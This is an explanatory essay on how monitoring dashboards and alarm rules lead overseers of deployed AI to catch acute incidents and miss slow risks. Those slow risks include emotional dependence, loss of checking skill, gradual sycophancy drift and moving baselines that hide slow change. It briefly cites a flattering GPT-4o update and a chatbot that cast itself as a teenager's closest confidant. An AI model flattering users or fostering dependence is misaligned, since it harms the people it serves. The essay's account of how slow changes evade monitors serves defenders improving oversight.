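# How monitoring dashboards shape which AI risks human overseers watch

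## What overseers of deployed AI see, and what they might miss

A human overseer is responsible for watching an AI system that is already in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some overseers work for the developer, the company that trained the model. Others work for a regulator or for a deployer, such as a hospital or bank that has built the model into its own service. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who know the subject well enough to judge an output, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures.

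A popular chatbot produces more conversations in a day than a team could read in a year. Overseers therefore depend on telemetry, the data a running system automatically records about its use, outputs and faults. Most telemetry consists of logs, which list each request's time, model version, response time and sometimes its text. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognize one kind of content, scan the text and flag things like self-harm or weapons. Users contribute ratings and complaints, and billing systems contribute usage and cost. A dashboard is a screen that summarizes telemetry in counts, charts and alerts. An alert is a notice sent to a person when a rule or classifier is triggered, often because a measure has crossed a set value, called a threshold.

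The mix of signals varies with the setting. For a clinical system, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists alert rates, patterns of false positives (alerts with no real problem behind them), clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the AI, IT tickets and near-miss reports. Under its framework, senior clinicians and safety teams review these signals every week or month, and whenever an incident or a sudden shift in performance calls for it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch a system live and can intervene at once, from asynchronous oversight, in which they review its records periodically. Live dashboards are used for synchronous oversight.

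### A dashboard for ten million users

A hypothetical chatbot has ten million weekly users, who send it 300 million messages a week, or about 1.8 million an hour. The overseer on shift has six panels on the screen.

| Panel | What it shows | Refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times, error rates, outages by region | Every few seconds |
| Safety flags | Classifier flags per hour for self-harm, weapons, hacking and sexual content | Every minute |
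| Alert queue | Open alerts, sorted by severity and age | Live |
| User feedback | Share of thumbs-up ratings, complaints by topic | Hourly |
| Usage and cost | Active users, messages per user, session length, computing bill | Hourly |
| Model versions | Refusal and flag rates for the current and previous version | Daily |

The safety panel plots each reading against a baseline, the average for the same hour over the past four weeks. If the classifiers flag one message in 2,000, they produce about 900 flags an hour. A rule passes the highest-scoring one percent to the alert queue, so a new alert arrives every six or seven minutes, day and night.

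Suppose also that one percent of the users, 100,000 people, bring their personal troubles to the chatbot every day, and that this group grows by 2 percent a week. It gains 2,000 people in the first week, too few to notice on a chart of ten million users. After a year it has grown to 280,000. The logs contain all their messages, but no dashboard panel counts these users. Messages per user might rise slowly, and anyone who noticed would probably take it as good news.

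### Acute incidents and slow risks

An acute incident is a harmful event with a clear time and place, such as an outage, a data leak or a jailbreak (a user tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). A slow risk is a harm that builds up through many small changes, none of which would count as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing "standing conditions", meaning ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations, with no distinct beginning and no point at which anyone could call them resolved.

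Users' growing emotional reliance on a chatbot is the best-studied example. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for taking personal issues to a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among those assigned non-personal topics, neither preference changed much. These are stated preferences, which may not match what people do. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This correlation should be taken seriously, but it doesn't establish that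 companionship lowers well-being, because nearly two thirds of the sample was missing from the second survey and users weren't randomly assigned.

No single five-minute chat in the ChatGPT experiment would have warranted an alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the same rate held for the invented chatbot, it would have 15,000 such users a week. The usual charts may also not reveal these users. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length, the figure shown on the example's usage panel.

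People may also lose the skill of checking a chatbot's work, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent that wrote code. Some of the code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied test didn't catch. Participants usually did further checks, but in about half of these cases none of their checks could have revealed the error. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. The study is a snapshot and does not show anyone's skill declining, but it suggests why a decline would be hard to see in telemetry, since people who feel sure of their checking have no reason to complain.

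Overseers can also miss drift, a gradual change in a system's behavior, inputs or effects. Suppose each update to the invented chatbot makes it agree with mistaken users half a percentage point more often. The version panel compares each release only with the one before, so it never shows more than a tiny change, even though the total reaches six points after twelve updates. Drift is also harder to reverse. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that made its model flatter users in April 2025, but if the same change had built up over a dozen updates, withdrawing the latest one would have undone little of it.

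Some slow risks end in an acute incident, and an overseer who learns of them only from that incident learns too late. Shi and colleagues recount Senate testimony from the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot had gradually presented itself as his closest confidant.

### Why slow risks could matter

The harms above fall on individuals, but two works of AI risk theory argue that slow processes could endanger whole societies. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the usual picture, which it calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different places. These disruptions interact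 and weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and rights violations have been weakening societies for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and distrust stops governments from coordinating a response. Any dashboard would show the cyberattack, but in the story it is fatal because of the years of damage that came before it.

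Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but with a different argument. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. If AI takes over that work, both forms of influence weaken. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, much as states that rely on oil revenue do now. Losing influence in one system can also weaken it in another, because economic power can buy political influence, which then changes the rules of the economy. By the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, even though no AI system has seized control. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy might look healthy by traditional measures during much of this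 process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organized against them and changed their course, and a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition is implausible. This is a strong objection to treating either scenario as a forecast. But people can only oppose what somebody has noticed, so what overseers notice matters just as much. Neither scenario is evidence about overseers, and a company's dashboard would show at most a small part of either one.

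### The claim, in six steps

The claim being tested is that dense, real-time telemetry draws overseers' attention toward immediate, countable incidents and away from harms that build up slowly. A warning sign, such as the growing number of users with personal troubles, has to get through six steps before anyone with authority can respond to it, and it can be lost at any of them.

1. Measuring. Someone must decide to record the thing at all. Nobody at the invented company counts these users, and one practitioner quoted by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, thought current monitoring was aimed mostly at incidents.
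2. Alerting. A rule has to fire. Growth of 2 percent a week may never set off a rule written for sudden jumps.
3. Queuing. An alert about the trend would join more than 200 others that day and wait its turn.
4. Noticing. The overseer who opens it must recognize a real change in what looks like a nearly flat line.
5. Prioritizing. Having noticed, the overseer must spend time on it while newer and louder problems are open.
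6. Reporting. The finding must reach the people who can change the product, in a form that survives being summarized.

Small disadvantages compound along such a path. If, for illustration, there were six independent steps, and an acute incident had a 95 percent chance of getting through each one while a slow risk had an 80 percent chance, about 74 percent of acute incidents would reach the top but only 26 percent of slow risks. The right remedy depends on where a risk is lost, because a better screen cannot help with a harm that nobody measured, and a new metric does little good if the overseer has no time to look at it.

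### The rival view

There is a respectable case that dashboards reveal slow trends rather than hide them. A person reading chats one at a time could not tell that a pattern had gone from 1 percent of conversations to 1.2 percent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a chat could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. Severe forms turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper also found a slow trend in a separate set of chats on which users had submitted feedback, where moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed.

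The same study shows how much the choice of data affects what overseers see. Users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a dashboard panel tracking satisfaction would have counted them as successes. Privacy limits also restricted the analysis to single transcripts, so it could not track one person's growing reliance from month to month.

Theorists of slow-building AI risks also want more monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics of human influence and for closer monitoring of how deployed systems affect their users. In response to the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to track, Kasirzadeh proposes watching for critical thresholds and early signs of instability.

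The rival view also holds that overseers may be right to put acute harm first. A data leak gets worse by the hour, while a preference shift that took a month to develop will look much the same tomorrow. Gomez and colleagues criticize incident rules for missing cumulative harm, but they also want some events escalated before anyone has confirmed damage, such as a model helping with a biological weapon. They justify this when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Few slow risks leave so little time to intervene.

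So we learn little from the fact that overseers deal with a jailbreak before a trend line. To support the claim, we would need to show that they never get to the trend line, or get to it later than they would have without the live screen.

### Direct evidence so far

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how monitoring dashboards affect which risks AI overseers notice. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of overseers a live dashboard and another a periodic summary of the same telemetry, planting a sudden incident and a slow trend in the data, and recording what each group found and acted on.

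The closest field study is by Faas and colleagues, who spent three months following eight university tutors as they reviewed logs from an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on. When the researchers added a filter for choosing which conversations to review, seven of the eight valued being able to concentrate on the more stimulating ones. This hints that overseers who can choose what to review pick what interests them, which is not necessarily what is most harmful. But all the tutors worked from periodic logs, so the study could not compare these with a live dashboard, and it did not measure which problems the tutors missed.

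Two other studies address parts of the claim. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use whose operators spent half an hour a week looking at its output as a user would. They kept finding failures that the automated checks had missed, but the study drew its cases from failures that had already slipped past the tests, which biases the comparison in favor of human review.

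For most of the six steps, then, the better evidence comes from analysts in security operations centers (teams that guard an organization's computer networks, usually around the clock), content moderators and intelligence officers, who have been monitoring other things for longer. They work with alerts and queues similar to an AI overseer's, but their adversaries, training and legal duties are often different, so findings from their work apply to AI only by inference.

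## Which risks get turned into numbers

Overseers can only watch what somebody has decided to count, and some harms are much easier to count than others. A risk must meet four conditions before it can appear on a dashboard: people agree on a definition of the harm, there is an event to count, the overseer holds data in which that event appears, and the effect follows its cause quickly enough for someone to connect the two. An outage meets all four. People agree that a server that doesn't answer is down, each failed request is an event, the company's logs record it, and the failures start within seconds of the faulty update.

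Users' emotional reliance, the loss of checking skill and drift in a model's behavior each fall short somewhere.

| Risk | Agreed definition | Event to count | Data the overseer holds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Yes | A failed request | Yes | Seconds |
| Emotional reliance | In part | A message that suggests attachment | Chats, but not the user's life outside them | Weeks or months |
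| Loss of checking skill | No | None, since a missed error leaves no trace | Very little | Months or years |
| Drift in the model's behavior | Yes, once someone picks a behavior | A wrong answer on a fixed test | Yes | None for one update, months for the total |

A company can measure a slow risk if it wants to, as OpenAI has done with emotional reliance. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a detailed guide its staff wrote to what unhealthy attachment looks like in a chat, such as a user who puts the model ahead of relationships, obligations or their own well-being. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users (the figure given earlier) and 0.03 percent of messages matched them. OpenAI also decided to add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models.

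Small classifier errors can distort this number, though. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one more message in every 10,000, the measured rate would rise from 0.03 to 0.04 percent, an increase of a third with no change in the users. Clinicians also disagreed when they rated the model's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, reaching the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its tools and definitions keep changing. Comparability matters more for a slow risk than for an outage, because a slow risk may show up only in the trend.

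OpenAI's reported progress also concerns the model more than its users. The company estimated that an update cut replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the model's safety document, OpenAI describes a test that also checks whether replies break its policies. A person could become steadily more dependent on a chatbot even if every reply passed these checks. Measuring users directly would still require a standard for healthy chatbot use, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that there was still no consensus on one.

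Loss of skill at checking AI output is much harder to count. When someone overlooks an error in a chatbot's work, the lapse leaves nothing for a log to record. Sharma and colleagues, in their study of Claude conversations, did not treat losing a skill as harmful in itself. They considered someone with GPS no worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. They made an exception for skills people need to see the world accurately, which probably include checking an AI's answers. But a transcript shows what a person asked, not which errors they would have caught a year earlier. An employer could measure the skill by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many its staff catch, but it would have to repeat the test over months, and ordinary telemetry could not replace it.

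Drift in a model's behavior is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer can ask every version the same questions and count the wrong answers. For the invented chatbot, twelve such tests would have shown the six-point rise in how often it agreed with mistaken users. The overseers mainly lacked a fixed baseline for comparison, rather than data.

### What practitioners find hard to measure

Rao and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, asked practitioners what makes deployed AI hard to monitor and published their report, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from outside government and one with 157 people. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the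 same way. The table lists these categories beside the panels of the invented chatbot's dashboard.

| Category | What overseers want to know | Panel on the invented dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Model versions |
| Operational | Is the service steady? | Service health, usage and cost |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good and the system transparent to people? | User feedback |
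| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Safety flags, alert queue |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | None |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people flourish? | None |

The list includes large-scale impacts, so the field is aware of slow and widespread harms. Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention in both the workshops and the papers. For operational monitoring, this may be because engineers have had good tools for monitoring software for well over a decade.

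But practitioners were much further along in measuring some categories than others. For functionality, they mostly wanted better ways to measure things they had already identified, while for large-scale impacts they were still asking how to define an impact. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who wondered how an incident database could record a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them.

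The uncertainty extended to monitoring in general. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Others raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. One thought that teams should look harder at the telemetry they already have on how people use these systems. If so, the logs may already contain some signs of slow harm. To keep their own work manageable, Rao and colleagues covered only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, leaving out broader economic trends and other measures of society at large.

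This evidence is all opinion, drawn from workshop notes and published papers. It shows that specialists find slow harms hard to measure, but the study did not include a count of what real dashboards contain.

### When only one task earns a reward

Once a company has a number, it can reward people for improving it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when a job has two parts and the employer can measure only one. One of its examples is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity. Similarly, an overseer who is rewarded for clearing alerts may spend less time looking for slow risks.

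The work is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the company and costs the overseer C(t₁, t₂) in effort. The company cannot see the hours directly. It sees only a noisy measure of the work on alerts, such as the number closed:

x = t₁ + ε

Here ε is random error with variance σ². The company pays w = αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of x. The same logic would apply if the reward were promotion or praise instead of a bonus.

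The overseer works on alerts until the burden of an extra hour, C₁, equals what that hour earns, α. Searching for slow risks earns nothing, so the overseer stops when an extra hour would become a burden, at C₂ = 0. This can still be a fair number of hours, because people do some work for its own sake. The effect of raising α depends on C₁₂, which is how much an extra hour on alerts adds to the burden of an extra hour on slow risks. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete for the same time and energy, so a higher α increases the hours spent on alerts (t₁) and reduces the hours spent on slow risks (t₂).

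Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the company to set:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour spent on alerts and on slow risks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how many hours the overseer takes from slow risks for each hour added to alerts, so the numerator is the gain from another hour on alerts minus the value of the work it displaces. The overseer's dislike of risk is r. The denominator shrinks the reward further if the measure is noisy or if the overseer dislikes risk.

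Suppose the overseer's cost is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂), where the last term is the satisfaction of doing the work. With no reward, the overseer spends 10 hours on each task. With a reward of α = 3, the overseer spends 14 hours on alerts and 8 on slow risks. With α = 6, the overseer spends 18 hours on alerts and 6 on slow risks. Total hours rise, and every chart of closed alerts improves.

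Whether the company is better off depends on what the lost hours were worth. If an hour on slow risks is worth the same as an hour on alerts, a reward of 3 is a good trade, because the company gains four hours on alerts and loses two on slow risks. If an hour on slow risks is worth three times as much, the company gains four hours and loses the equivalent of six. The numerator of the formula is then 1 − 3 × ½, which is negative, so the company should pay no reward for closing alerts. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case in which the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the other one, and if the neglected task is essential, a fixed wage is best.

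The result fails if C₁₂ is zero or negative. For example, reading alerts might teach an overseer what normal use looks like and make trends easier to spot, so rewarding work on alerts would increase both kinds of work. The result also fails if different people do the two jobs, or if work on alerts isn't rewarded. If a company displays a count of closed alerts but judges nobody by it, α is zero and the model predicts no loss of attention to slow risks. Any distraction caused by a live screen would then need a psychological explanation.

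### The case of content moderation

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, shows how a company can turn risks into numbers. Removal counts are the number of posts a platform takes down, response time is how long a rule-breaking post stays up, and prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content.

Facebook had good reasons to make prevalence its main measure. Schultz (2018), then the company's vice president of analytics, argued in *Hard Questions* that response time was the wrong focus, because a hateful post with a million views in ten minutes is far worse than one with ten views in half an hour. Some posts also get far more views than others, as Facebook (2019) explained, so counting posts is a poor way to measure how many people saw them. Removal counts rise when moderators improve, but also when abuse increases. Facebook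 (2021) made a similar criticism of its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before any user reported it. The rate had passed 97 percent for hate speech, but it did not measure what the company had missed. Prevalence includes missed content, because staff estimate it by taking a sample of what users see and labeling the content that shouldn't be there.

Prevalence is an estimate that Facebook publishes every quarter, not a live count of incidents. It can show slow trends, such as the drop of almost 50 percent in hate speech prevalence that the company announced in 2021.

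The weakness of prevalence is that it counts views without accounting for the impact of each view or who saw the content. Schultz defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. He wrote that views were easy to count, but Facebook had no way to compare the impact of, say, hate speech and graphic violence numerically. Staff instead ranked the categories by judgment and dealt first with whatever seemed most imminently dangerous.

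Suppose a platform has a million users who each see 1,000 posts a week, and 0.05 percent of these billion views are of bullying. That rate is close to Instagram's, which Meta (2022) put at 4 to 5 views in every 10,000. The platform then has 500,000 views of bullying a week. Prevalence is 0.05 percent whether these views are spread evenly, so that each user sees one bullying post every two weeks, or all go to the same 5,000 users, who each see 100 a week, a tenth of everything in their feeds.

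AI developers' figures can have the same gap. At OpenAI's rates, the hypothetical chatbot's 15,000 emotionally attached users would send 90,000 messages a week that suggest attachment, or about six each. Publishing the rates for both users and messages is more informative than publishing one, but neither shows whether the same 15,000 people come back every week, which matters for any harm that builds up in a person over time.

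Prevalence also misses harm from content that breaks no rule, such as a flattering holiday photo that can make other users feel worse about themselves. Instagram's researchers wanted to track bad experiences beyond rule-breaking every half-year. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became public in a court case, describe their survey of a random sample of users in the summer of 2021, which asked each person about five of 22 kinds of experience. Among girls aged 13 to 15, 27.4 percent said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6 percent of boys the same age. Prevalence can miss bullying too. Tech Newsday (2021) reported in *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* that the company's figure covered only cases it could judge without further information, such as a user's report.

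A dashboard that tracks user reports can miss most bad experiences. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), Bejar, a former safety leader at Facebook and later a consultant to Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee that 51 percent of Instagram users surveyed said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1 percent of them reported the content, and only 2 percent of those who reported it got it taken down. At those rates, 5,100 out of 10,000 users would have a bad experience, but the dashboard would show 51 reports.

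The survey figures also need careful reading. The 22 experiences include seeing too many ads and having the app crash. The research team also lowered its estimate of the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who received unwanted sexual advances in a week, from 24.4 percent to 13 percent. A high survey figure and a low prevalence can both be correct, because the survey measures the share of people affected rather than the share of views. If the bullying on the invented platform reached users at random, about 39 percent of them would see at least one bullying post a week (1 − 0.9995^1000). The choice of measure matters because managers work to improve the number they are held accountable for.

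Bejar's account of Meta fits the two-task model well. He testified that metrics determined how many people worked in a department, that employees had concrete incentives to improve them, and that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist." *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a press article, reports that he and a colleague said managers who had built their careers on improving prevalence were unreceptive to the survey team's approach. In the article, a Meta spokesman called the idea of a conflict between the two approaches absurd and said the company acted on both.

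In Meta's favor, the company paid for the survey, and documents that Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) released say that the team received more resources to create it, although Instagram did not adopt all of the team's proposals for regular measurement and goals. Bejar was also a critic arguing for regulation, and one company's history cannot show what its managers would have done without prevalence targets. But the case shows that measuring a slow harm is not enough to make executives act on it. Bejar sent the findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, and by his account they did essentially nothing in response.

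### Europe's yearly risk assessments

The European Union's Digital Services Act tries to make platforms consider a wider range of risks. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" their services create each year, and to reduce them. The assessments must cover the design of a platform's algorithms as well as the posts that break its rules. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that independent auditors then check the work.

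But the law does not specify what to count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the law lists categories of systemic risk without giving a single definition. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025, and found no official guidance on method. Every platform took a different approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner. In September 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* (Rebrean, Malgieri and Wagner) still called the identification and assessment of risks to fundamental rights "methodologically underspecified."

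TikTok's assessments show what a company can leave out when it has such freedom. In February 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm its users. According to the Commission, the company had disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok almost certainly logs both, so it probably had the data but did not treat them as signs of harm.

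A second preliminary finding, in November 2026, concerned the "rabbit hole effect." TikTok's feed can keep recommending videos similar to those a user has already watched. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes sequences about sadness, isolation or body image. A moderator might approve every video in such a sequence, because the harm comes from the repetition. Prevalence would not capture this harm, both because no video breaks a rule and because the exposure falls on a small group.

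Neither finding is final. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February one "categorically false and entirely meritless." If the Commission is right, though, the case also counts against part of the claim about live dashboards, because TikTok left these signs out of a yearly assessment rather than a live display. An annual report will also omit a harm that nobody has chosen to measure, so giving overseers slower data would not be enough to make them see it.

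## Why alarm thresholds miss gradual change

A company that measures a slow harm still needs a rule for when to alert someone. Most alarm rules work well for outages and other sudden jumps, but they often miss a gradual rise, even when the logs contain all the data needed to see it.

### The three-sigma rule

The ordinary alarm rule relies on the standard deviation, written σ (sigma), which measures how far readings usually stray from their average. If x is the new reading and μ is the baseline, then

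z = (x − μ) / σ

is the distance between them in standard deviations. The software sends an alert when z is above 3 or below −3. Suppose the invented chatbot's classifiers normally flag 900 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 30. An hour with 1,000 flags (z = 3.3) triggers an alert, and an hour with 980 (z = 2.7) does not. The rule has no memory, so even a hundred hours in a row at 980 would trigger nothing.

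Statisticians compare alarm rules by their average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, because any alarm is then false, and short when something has. If readings follow a bell curve and the alarm limits are set three standard deviations from the usual average, 0.27 percent of readings fall outside the limits when nothing has changed, causing a false alarm about once in 370 readings. If the true average then rises by half a standard deviation, the chance of an alarm is still only 0.64 percent per reading, so the average run length is 155 readings, or about five months with one reading a day.

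More frequent readings can make slow changes harder to catch. The chatbot's safety panel refreshes every minute, and a three-sigma rule gives a false alarm about once every 370 readings, or roughly four times a day on every measure. Engineers would probably widen the limits in response. If the noise in each minute is independent, a one-minute reading also has about 38 times the standard deviation of a daily average (the square root of 1,440). A rise of half a standard deviation on the daily chart would therefore be only about 0.013 standard deviations on the minute-by-minute chart, too small to see. This supports the claim that real-time data can obscure slow risks, but averaging the same data by day or week recovers the signal.

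### Adding up small changes

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, gives the alarm a memory by keeping a running total of small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

At each reading, the software adds the new z to the previous total and subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary noise doesn't accumulate. If the result is negative, it sets the total to zero, which stops a long run of low readings from hiding a later rise. It sends an alert when the total, S_t, exceeds a limit, h. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls.

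A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through a series with a baseline of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, in which the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The chart keeps a running total of each reading's distance above the baseline, measured in standard deviations, minus an allowance (k) of 0.5. It signals when the total passes a threshold (h) of 5. Reading 8 raises the total from 0.14 to 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59, and it keeps growing.

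| Reading | Value | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. No reading reaches the three-sigma limit of 65. The highest, 60.7, comes at reading 4, before the change, so a person looking for the biggest spike would look in the wrong place.

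The chapter also gives average run lengths for both rules.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation four times as fast as the three-sigma rule and produces fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule detects large shifts faster, but by less than one reading, and the chapter notes that people often use both together.

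CUSUM also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose k, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the shift one wants to detect, so they must decide in advance how small a change matters. The published run lengths assume independent readings, but in telemetry one busy hour tends to follow another, which can make false alarms much more common. Most importantly, both rules need a stable baseline.

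### When the baseline moves with the data

Suppose a measure rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the software compares each day with the average of the previous seven. In a steady rise, that average equals the level four days ago, the middle of the window. Each new reading is therefore about 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 standard deviations above that average. The gap is still 0.2 on day 200, when the measure has risen by 10 standard deviations. Under a three-sigma rule, a gap of 0.2 raises the daily chance of an alarm only from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 310.

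Switching to CUSUM would not help. The average z of 0.2 is smaller than the allowance of 0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Ignoring random noise, the two rules and two baselines give these results for the same 200 days of data:

| Alarm rule | Baseline | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | Previous seven days | Never |
| CUSUM | Previous seven days | Never |
| Three-sigma | Fixed at the start | Day 61 |
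| CUSUM | Fixed at the start | Day 24 |

The invented chatbot's four-week baseline has the same problem. Even if its overseers counted the users who bring it their personal troubles, a group growing by 2 percent a week would always be about 5 percent above its recent average, even after a year, when it had almost tripled.

Azure Monitor, Microsoft's service for watching cloud software, offers "dynamic thresholds" that adapt to hourly, daily and weekly patterns and are set using the last ten days of data. The service detects long outages and excludes them from that data, but a slow change can shift the thresholds without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* warns that "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert."

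Public health agencies use moving baselines too. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of rules used at the US Centers for Disease Control. The simplest version raises an alarm when a count exceeds the mean of the previous seven days by three standard deviations (*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*). Another version leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and the current day so that the first cases of an outbreak don't raise the baseline. In the example above, the gap would lift the reading from 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations above its baseline, still far too little to set off an alarm.

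A moving baseline suits these agencies because they are looking for outbreaks. Flu cases rise every winter, and *FluBreaks*, a study of early epidemic detection, notes that a shorter baseline period protects an alarm from seasonal changes. Noufaily and colleagues add that the American rules are particularly useful when there is little past data. A newly launched AI product would also have little past data.

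Growth and new releases give AI companies further reasons to update their alert limits. If a chatbot's users doubled, a fixed limit on the number of flags would trigger alerts every day, even if each user behaved exactly as before. A new model might write longer answers or refuse different requests, so the old baseline would no longer apply. Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits* quotes Microsoft making a similar case against manual limits, which "can quickly become outdated."

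*Q-TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum communication links, describes a trade-off between comparing a monitor's readings with a fixed reference and comparing them with a moving one. With a fixed reference, harmless drift in the equipment adds up and makes real attacks harder to distinguish. If the reference moves, an attack that builds up more slowly than the reference period can escape detection. The study's design therefore uses both, and relies on the fixed reference to catch the slow attack eventually.

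### Small changes in many measures, and tests at their ceiling

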